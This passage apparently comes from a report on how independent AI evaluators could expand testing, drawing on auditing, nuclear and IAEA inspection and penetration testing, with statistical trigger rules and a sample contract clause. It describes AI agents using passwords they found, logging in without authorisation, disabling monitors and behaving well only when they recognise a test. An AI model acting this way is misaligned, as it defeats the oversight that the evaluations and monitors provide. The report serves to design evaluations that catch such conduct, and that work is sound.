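Auditors also work from samples, but they have to judge what an error means. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 2810 requires an auditor to consider changing the audit plan if the errors found so far suggest that others exist and that together they could be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. The same applies if the total found so far is approaching that level. ISA 450, the international standard on the subject, is very similar.

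Under this rule, a small error in a sample can justify more testing. Suppose an auditor checks $2 million of a company's $100 million in invoices and finds that they overstate sales by $40,000. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests an overstatement of about $2 million across all the invoices. If the auditor has set the limit at $2.5 million, an estimate that close to the limit is a reason to check more invoices, and the client can't dismiss the error as rounding.

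Auditors treat a failed control slightly differently. If a company requires two signatures on large payments and the auditor finds a payment with only one, the payment may still be legitimate. Under the international standard ISA 330, the auditor must ask what happened, then decide whether to test the control further or stop relying on it and check the payments directly. An AI evaluator who found a gap in a monitor could likewise test the monitor again or read the transcripts it was supposed to check.

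An audit client will often say that an error was a one-off. ISA 530, on sampling, allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and requires the auditor to do additional work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest of the population. This rule would apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. A developer that blamed a faulty set-up would have to accept more testing before anyone set the result aside.

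Auditing also has a detailed procedure for refusals. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor whose client restricts the work in a way that will probably affect the opinion must:

1. ask management to remove the restriction;
2. if management refuses, tell the board or its equivalent, and look for another way to get the evidence;
3. if there is none, and the missing evidence could hide a material but contained error, issue a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair except for the matter the auditor couldn't check;
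4. if the possible error could undermine the accounts as a whole, resign where that is practicable and legal, or else issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion.

PCAOB standards are stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. When these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

The steps would suit an AI evaluation because the evaluator needs no legal power to take them. "No opinion" would be clear at a glance, like the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. They also suggest that an AI developer's system card, its published account of a model's abilities and risks, is comparable to a company's financial statements. An evaluator could therefore give an opinion on the system card, using the same few grades that investors already know.

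An auditor's opinion is powerful because the law backs it. A company listed in the United States must file audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept them if the auditor disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because the auditor's work was restricted. In most places, an AI developer whose evaluator disclaimed an opinion could still launch immediately.

Auditors can also add up the errors they find because they measure them in dollars. An AI evaluator who finds one stolen password and three deceptive answers has no agreed way to combine them, or to judge how close the total is to an unacceptable level.

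In most audits the return to normal is informal, since the auditor stops once the evidence is sufficient. But when an auditor has publicly reported a serious weakness in a company's controls, the company can hire the auditor under another PCAOB standard, AS 6115, to report on whether the weakness still exists. The company pays for the extra work and has good reason to want it. Developers might accept harsher findings more readily if they too could have a fix confirmed before the next full evaluation.

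Brundage and colleagues warn that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the public tends to expect a guarantee when auditors promise only reasonable assurance. If an AI evaluator adopted the auditors' grades of assurance, the public would probably misunderstand them in the same way.

### Problems at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to inspect a power plant. The table is in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, an inspection manual chapter that the NRC reissued in May 2026. According to an earlier edition, the matrix sorts plants by performance and gives the range of actions the agency may take at each level.

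The matrix combines inspectors' findings with performance figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each finding or figure gets a colour, from green for very little safety significance through white and yellow to red. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of about one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

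The worse the colours, the deeper the supplemental inspection. Under the thresholds in the editions before 2026, the main steps were roughly these:

| The plant has | Inspection procedure | What the inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| One or two white results | 95001 | Review the company's explanation and repair |
| One yellow result, or several white ones in related areas | 95002 | Judge for themselves how far the problem extends |
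| A red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | 95003 | Examine the plant broadly, including its safety culture |

Beyond these lies a further level, unacceptable performance, at which the NRC doesn't allow the plant to run.

The matrix is less mechanical than the factory rule. According to an NRC document explaining the matrix, crossing a threshold leads the agency to consider "a similar range of actions", and the NRC can depart from the matrix. Plant owners can also contest a colour before it becomes final, which may take months. Even so, an owner with a white finding knows fairly well what to expect.

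A plant returns to normal oversight once inspectors accept that its operator has understood and fixed the problem, but a finding has traditionally counted for at least a year even if the fix comes sooner. The worst plants take much longer. The NRC moved the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts to the third level of extra inspection in September 2015 and returned it to normal oversight in March 2019, less than three months before it closed permanently.

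A nuclear plant can hardly refuse an inspector. The NRC can issue orders, impose fines and suspend a licence, and it keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, according to Charnock and colleagues. Federal rules give these inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and forbid the plant to tell its staff that an inspector is present unless the inspector asks. Meat inspection rules are stricter. Charnock and colleagues note that no one may slaughter animals for human food in the United States unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so a slaughterhouse that refuses its inspector has to stop production.

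AI evaluators could borrow two questions from the NRC's supplemental inspections: where else the same fault exists ("extent of condition"), and what other faults the same cause might have produced ("extent of cause"). After the stray login, an evaluator asking the first question would look for other agents that had used passwords they happened to find. If training turned out to have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any available route, an evaluator asking the second would look for deleted files, disabled monitors and other shortcuts that have nothing to do with passwords. A contract could require evaluators to ask both questions after any serious finding, and the answers would set a sensible limit on how far testing expands.

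The nuclear colour ratings would be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a broken pump matters because they have detailed models of how a reactor fails, but nobody can say how much one unauthorised login raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Developers and evaluators could agree on a cruder scale based on what happened, ranking a failed attempt lowest, a success inside a sealed test higher, and contact with a real outside system highest. Such a scale would be useful, but its levels would be negotiated rather than measured, and a developer could reasonably argue that a clumsy success was less worrying than a sophisticated failed attempt.

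### North Korea refuses an inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its model agreement with states, INFCIRC/153, allows "special inspections" if the agency considers the information a state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate. An inspection is special if it goes beyond the routine amount, requires access to additional information or places, or both. This definition is close to that of test expansion in an AI evaluation.

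The agreement requires the state and the agency to consult at once, and extra access normally needs the state's consent. Disagreements can go to arbitration, but that could easily take longer than the state would need to hide the evidence. The agreement therefore lets the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, decide that access is "essential and urgent". The state must then act without delay, even if arbitration is under way.

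North Korea tested these provisions soon after its own agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. But the plutonium and nuclear waste that inspectors sampled didn't match, which suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency couldn't tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

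American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and samples from them might have settled the question. On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

Later that month, the board saw the photographs, declared access essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which its agreement depended. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in breach of the agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

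The inspectors never carried out the special inspection. In 1994, North Korea removed the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about its past production. A deal with the United States that October froze the programme but put off the question of the two sites for years.

The IAEA had a treaty, a written trigger, a board that acted within weeks and a route to the Security Council, and the refusal still succeeded. Escalation can't secure access if nobody at the top is willing to accept the consequences of forcing it. An AI evaluator whose final appeal is to a developer's own board should expect escalation to achieve less.

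But the procedure turned the refusal into a formal breach with a date, and other governments could act on that without having to work out who was right about the waste. AI contracts could copy the provision that made this possible, under which urgent access doesn't wait for the dispute to end. In the invented test, the developer would open the server's logs on the named expert's order and argue about the principle afterwards. The agency's case was also strong because it rested on a measured discrepancy. METR also measured a discrepancy at OpenAI when it counted how many of the attacking agents were missing from its transcripts.

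In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which made extra access more routine. In states that choose to accept it, inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, without first declaring the state's explanations inadequate. A special inspection sounds like an accusation, and a state that accepts one seems to admit it had something to explain. AI developers are probably sensitive to the same implication. An evaluation agreement could include a few extra requests in every engagement, whatever the results, so that a request wouldn't suggest a problem.

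### A door outside the agreed building

Of the five fields, penetration testing is the closest to AI evaluation in its daily work. Brundage and colleagues name SP 800-115, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), among the field's codes of good practice. According to the guide, rules of engagement authorise a team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission.

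A security tester needs permission for anything the agreed rules don't cover. Suppose a tester is attacking a company's web server and finds a password that seems to open its payroll system, which isn't on the agreed list. The tester records where the password was but doesn't use it, and calls the contact named in the rules. The contact finds out who owns the payroll system, since an outside firm may run it. If the owner agrees, the parties add the system to the list in writing, with dates and permitted methods, and the tester carries on. If not, the tester describes the password in the report and states that nobody tried it.

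A tester has a strong personal reason to make that call, because using the password without permission may be a crime. Permission from the wrong person may not protect the tester much. In September 2019, police arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, but county officials disputed the administration's authority over a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

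Most of this applies to AI without any new law. The NIST guide's template for the rules includes a chain of contacts, criteria for halting the test, and a process for resuming it. Anthropic had to work out how to resume its cyber evaluations after it had already stopped them in July 2026. A developer likewise can't authorise tests against systems it doesn't own, however broad its contract with the evaluator is.

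In a penetration test, the person who finds a way into a system also decides whether to use it. In an AI evaluation, however, the agent under test may use it within seconds, and the evaluator finds out afterwards from the logs. The test environment therefore has to enforce the rule to stop and ask, through a sealed network or a monitor that halts the run, because a contract between two organisations doesn't restrain the agent.

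Security testers also score flaws on a common severity scale from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. People often dispute the scores, but with a shared scale, contracts can require that any flaw above 9 go to a senior manager the same day. An AI evaluator could use the scale to score a security flaw in a sandbox, but not to score a model's lying about its work.

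Owners in this field have a nearly absolute right to refuse a wider test. This works reasonably well because the owner usually wants to know about a weakness and suffers most if a criminal finds it first. An AI developer's own interest is a weaker safeguard, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers. The field is therefore a poor guide for an evaluator facing a reluctant developer.

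### Inspectors who had reasons not to look

A mature industry can have good rules and still miss the problems they are meant to catch. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for audit work. Andersen had the authority to demand more evidence, but if it annoyed Enron, it risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fees.

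Aviation had a similar problem. The US regulator let some Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of them felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who spoke up. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

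Most of the rules above depend on someone's judgement, which exposes them to this pressure. The factory rule is the least exposed because the inspector only has to count. That is a good reason to use countable triggers in AI evaluations wherever the parties can find them, particularly when the evaluator hopes to be invited back.

Auditing offers a partial solution when a trigger for wider testing occurs and nobody declares it. The PCAOB inspects auditors' files from finished audits, and its inspectors have repeatedly found careless and box-ticking work. The body that Brundage and colleagues propose to oversee AI auditors could pick a few finished evaluations each year and check the records for undeclared triggers. It would need access only to the evaluator's files, not to the developer's models, though the confidentiality terms would have to allow it.

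## How can a numerical trigger and a larger test be designed?

An AI evaluation can use a simple count as its trigger, as the factory inspection rule does. The parties can calculate beforehand how often the count will lead to more testing and what the extra testing will cost.

### A rule with two stages

Suppose the evaluator runs an agent once on each of 50 tasks. If at least one run shows a prohibited behaviour, such as using a password that nobody gave the agent, the evaluator does 250 more runs on new tasks. Otherwise the test ends. This illustrative rule doesn't come from any known contract. The calculations assume at first that the runs are independent.

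If the agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, the chance that the first 50 runs are all clean is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The rule therefore triggers about 64% of the time, and the expected number of runs is 50 + 0.64 × 250, or about 209. If the agent misbehaves in only 0.1% of runs, the rule triggers about 5% of the time and the expected number of runs is about 62. A developer with a fairly safe agent will usually pay for only 50 runs.

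However, an agent with a 2% failure rate still has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 50 runs without a failure, so 50 clean runs are weak evidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify software trained by reinforcement learning, gives the formula for the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test as 1 − δ^(1/N), where N is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5.8% after 50 clean runs, or about 1% after 300.

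Under this rule, though, the evaluator can never report zero failures in 300 runs, because it does the extra runs only after a failure. If all 250 extra runs are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. A developer whose agent failed once and then passed every extra run would have stronger evidence of safety than one whose agent passed at the start. The terms could let a developer whose agent passed at the start pay for the extra runs voluntarily.

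### Choosing the numbers

The rules in this table all have a maximum of 300 runs.

| First stage and trigger | Chance that a 2% agent passes the first stage | Expected runs at 2% | Chance that a 0.1% agent triggers more runs | Expected runs at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, one failure | 36% | 209 | 5% | 62 |
| 50 runs, two failures | 74% | 116 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 100 runs, one failure | 13% | 273 | 10% | 119 |
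| 100 runs, two failures | 40% | 219 | 0.5% | 101 |
| 150 runs, one failure | 5% | 293 | 14% | 171 |

Tripling the first stage to 150 runs cuts the chance of missing an agent with a 2% failure rate from 36% to 5%, but nearly triples the expected cost of testing a safe one. Requiring two failures before expanding the test almost eliminates unnecessary expansions, but with only 50 runs it misses the agent with the 2% failure rate three times out of four. A developer that worries more about a delayed launch than about computing costs might prefer 100 runs and two failures. That rule misses the same agent about as often as the original rule does, but expands the test a tenth as often when the failure rate is 0.1%.

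For rare dangers, there is a good argument for setting the trigger at a single failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares a clean test with a single failure as evidence of whether a harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, the single failure is stronger evidence if the given rate is below about 0.13%. For 50 runs, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 1.4%.

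If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, it will trigger an expansion in about 40% of tests of a safe agent. A person should read the flagged record before anyone declares the trigger met. Watching for many behaviours at once also makes an expansion more likely. If ten unrelated behaviours each occur at a rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one triggers an expansion is 39%, compared with 5% for a single behaviour.

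Official guidance doesn't settle these choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* advises evaluators to balance statistical power against budget and to check automatic scores against human judgement. But *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that this guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results.

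### Looking at the results before deciding

The two-stage rule has known error rates because the parties fix it before the first run. Those rates no longer apply if someone looks at the results and then decides whether to continue.

Suppose an evaluator runs a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm halfway through an evaluation and, if it finds nothing, runs it again on all the data at the end. The second test gives a false alarm another chance to occur, so the overall risk is about 8%. (It is less than 10% because the second test includes the data from the first.) According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing ten times in this way raises the risk to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% for each test would bring it back to 5%. He also wanted trial protocols to state in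 advance how many times the data would be tested, and when.

A developer can exploit the same effect if the agreement lets it repeat the 50 runs after a failed attempt and submit only the clean set. An agent that fails 2% of runs would then pass within three attempts about 74% of the time, so the agreement has to count every attempt.

Even a planned expansion can mislead if the evaluator pools the initial and new results. Agents with a 0.1% failure rate rarely trigger the rule, but those that do have already failed at least once. Their pooled failure rate over 300 runs averages about 0.43%, more than four times their true rate. The 250 new runs don't have this bias, so the evaluator should report them separately.

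Medical researchers have developed methods for repeated looks at accumulating data. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, proposed dividing patients into equal groups and deciding after each group whether to continue. O'Brien and Fleming published another set of stopping boundaries in 1979. In 1983 Lan and DeMets generalised the approach by allocating the permitted error over time, which allows a more flexible schedule, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). An evaluator with three planned looks could allocate a third of its permitted 5% error to each, or keep most of it for the last. Allocating more to the early looks would make it easier to raise an alarm before a launch.

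Abraham Wald's sequential method, developed for quality control in the 1940s, lets an inspector decide after every item whether to stop or continue testing. To compare failure rates of 0.1% and 2%, the evaluator starts with a score of 1. A failure is 20 times as likely at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the score by 20. A clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it reduces the score by about 2%. If the true rate is 0.1% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it. With one failure on run 30, the score would be about 11, so the evaluator would continue. A second failure on run 80 would raise it to about 90, and the evaluator could report that the rate is above 0.1%.

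*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to AI audits in which the auditor chooses each new case after seeing earlier results. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system's agreement with human readers was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and in some experiments the method reached a conclusion after about 20 cases. However, these failures were common, and a behaviour that occurs in one run out of a thousand would take far longer to find.

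Zhou and colleagues also prove that an auditor can't reliably declare a pass before using up the agreed budget, although it can declare a failure at any time. An expansion clause should have the same asymmetry. They warn that a pass certifies only that the system survived this particular audit. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems with real faults.

Other recent methods are designed mainly to save runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, it removed 57% to 97% of planned runs and barely changed the scores. Its standard target is an estimate within 2.5 percentage points, which is too coarse to separate a 0.1% agent from a 2% one, but the tool requires five times the precision when the measured rate falls below 1%. Pilditch cautions that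 the tool's intervals can be too narrow near zero. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) converts an ordinary fixed-size test into one that can stop early, which could suit parties whose contract already names a fixed-size test.

A test that can be stopped at any time may give a weaker bound on the failure rate than a fixed test. The bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) remains valid whenever the tester stops, but after 300 clean runs it allows a failure rate of up to about 10%, compared with 1% for the fixed test. An evaluator who needs to check the results only two or three times will usually do better to plan those checks in advance.

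### When one event is enough

A single attack on a hospital should start an investigation, even if the other 299 runs were clean. After 300 clean runs, a rate as high as 1% is still plausible, which would mean up to 100 events a day if users give the agent 10,000 tasks a day.

More runs are also an inefficient way to find very rare dangers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no dangerous behavior, and Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that evaluating several agents on one set of hacking exercises cost tens of thousands of dollars. Evaluators could instead extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability of bad answers to a small set of queries to forecast risks at the scale of real use. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling those users will send.

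A better test may help more than a larger one. In an example with invented rates, Kaur considers an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. One failed attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test for a harm with a 0.1% rate. Giving a specialist a week to design such an attack could therefore be worth more than paying for another 250 runs. The evaluator should keep the specialist's results out of the original count, since open-ended attacks change the set of test cases during testing (*EvalSafetyGap* (2026)).

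### Runs that aren't independent

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. Suppose the first 50 runs are ten tasks repeated five times each, and whether the agent misbehaves depends entirely on the task. If 2% of tasks cause misbehaviour, the rule triggers 18% of the time instead of 64%. Runs can also affect one another directly, as in the UK institute's 122 runs, where later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

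Running each task only once also has a drawback, because a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by sampling its answers to each prompt 20 times. A single answer would have misclassified about 7.5% of prompts, compared with 5% for the majority of three answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little further gain beyond 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

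After a trigger, the evaluator could, for example, use 50 of the 250 extra runs to repeat the task that failed and measure how reliably it causes the behaviour, and use the other 200 on new tasks. The evaluator would use only the new tasks to estimate how common the behaviour is overall. If none of those 200 runs showed the behaviour, the overall rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The terms also have to define a run. If the evaluator may rephrase a request up to ten times and count the set as one run, a 2% chance of failure per attempt becomes about 18% per run.

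### A model that recognises the test

An agent can pass any number of runs if it behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 15 of 300 clean runs would then be evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and its rate of misbehaviour in those conditions could be as high as 18%.

Models have some ability to tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Leading commercial models did well above chance, and the four open models ranked a test transcript as more test-like than a real one about 80% of the time. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). A model can also recognise a test without mentioning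 it.

The evidence is less clear on how much recognition changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. The effect probably varies between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

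*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right not to be reassured by good behaviour in such a test. A purely numerical rule would have counted the same result as a pass.

An expansion must therefore be able to change the kind of access as well as the number of runs. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until the model acted as it would with real users.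 Because the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves, the method may work less well on a model that developed it during ordinary training.

Evaluators could also read the model's full reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that leading developers now release only summaries of it. Records of real use would show how the model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test. A review of training records could show whether training rewarded the behaviour. Apollo Research suggests that an outside reviewer could publish only the conclusion, which would keep the developer's methods secret.

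### Retesting a fix

When the developer says it has repaired a fault, repeating only the tasks that exposed it overstates the repair, even if nobody cheats. In the invented two-week test, the agent made nine unauthorised logins in 600 runs. If every task had the same 1.5% chance of causing one, repeating the nine failed tasks once each would produce no unauthorised logins about 87% of the time, even without a repair.

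The developer may also have fixed only the nine cases already found. If it blocked the nine passwords the agent found, or trained the model on the nine tasks until it passed them, the agent might still use a tenth password. The evaluator should repeat the old tasks to catch a repair that clearly failed, but judge success on new tasks that the developer hasn't seen. The new tasks should vary the details, for example by putting the password in an email instead of a configuration file.

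New runs are less likely to expose a partial repair than a useless one. If the repair cuts the rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, all 200 new runs will be clean about 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would again take about 600 clean runs.

The evaluator can save effort by concentrating on the conditions that caused the fault. Suppose the agent could reach a working password in 150 of the original 600 runs, which means it misused one in 6% of those. Fifty clean runs on new tasks of that kind would give about as much evidence that the repair had some effect as 200 clean runs on ordinary tasks, but the result would apply only to tasks with a reachable password.

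### A sample clause

The following clause combines a numerical trigger, a severity trigger and a cap. The figures are illustrative, and "listed behaviour" means behaviour listed in a schedule that the parties would attach.

1. The evaluator runs the agent once on each of 50 tasks, chosen at random from an agreed pool. If at least one run shows a listed behaviour, and a second member of the evaluator's team confirms it from the record, the evaluator runs 250 further tasks from the pool.
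2. If the agent contacts a real outside system without permission, disables a monitor or conceals its actions from a person, one confirmed event is enough. The evaluator halts live runs and tells the developer's head of safety the same day. The developer opens the relevant records within two working days. Live runs resume when the named outside expert confirms that the agent can't reach a real system.
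3. If the evaluator has evidence that the model recognises the tests, the developer provides at least one further kind of access within three working days. The evaluator chooses from full reasoning records, supervised access to the model's internal workings, and records of ordinary use with customer data removed.
4. The evaluator may report a failure early under the sequential test in the schedule, but may not report a pass until it has completed all the runs that this clause requires. It reports the first 50 runs separately from any later ones, and includes every repeated or abandoned run.
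5. If the developer repairs a fault, the evaluator tests the repair on at least 50 new tasks of the kind that failed. The developer does not see these tasks in advance.
6. Together, all work under this clause beyond the first 50 runs may add no more than 300 runs, ten working days and $60,000 in costs to the developer. Days lost to a safety halt or to late access don't count towards the ten. If the evaluator reaches the cap, it stops and reports which questions remain open.

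An unauthorised login inside a sealed test network would fall under item 1, and one on another company's server would fall under item 2. At $100 a run, the 250 extra runs would cost the developer $25,000, but the expected cost at signing would be only about $1,200 for an agent with a 0.1% rate. A developer that can't risk ten extra days before a launch could pay for 150 runs at the start and agree to a shorter expansion if one of them fails.
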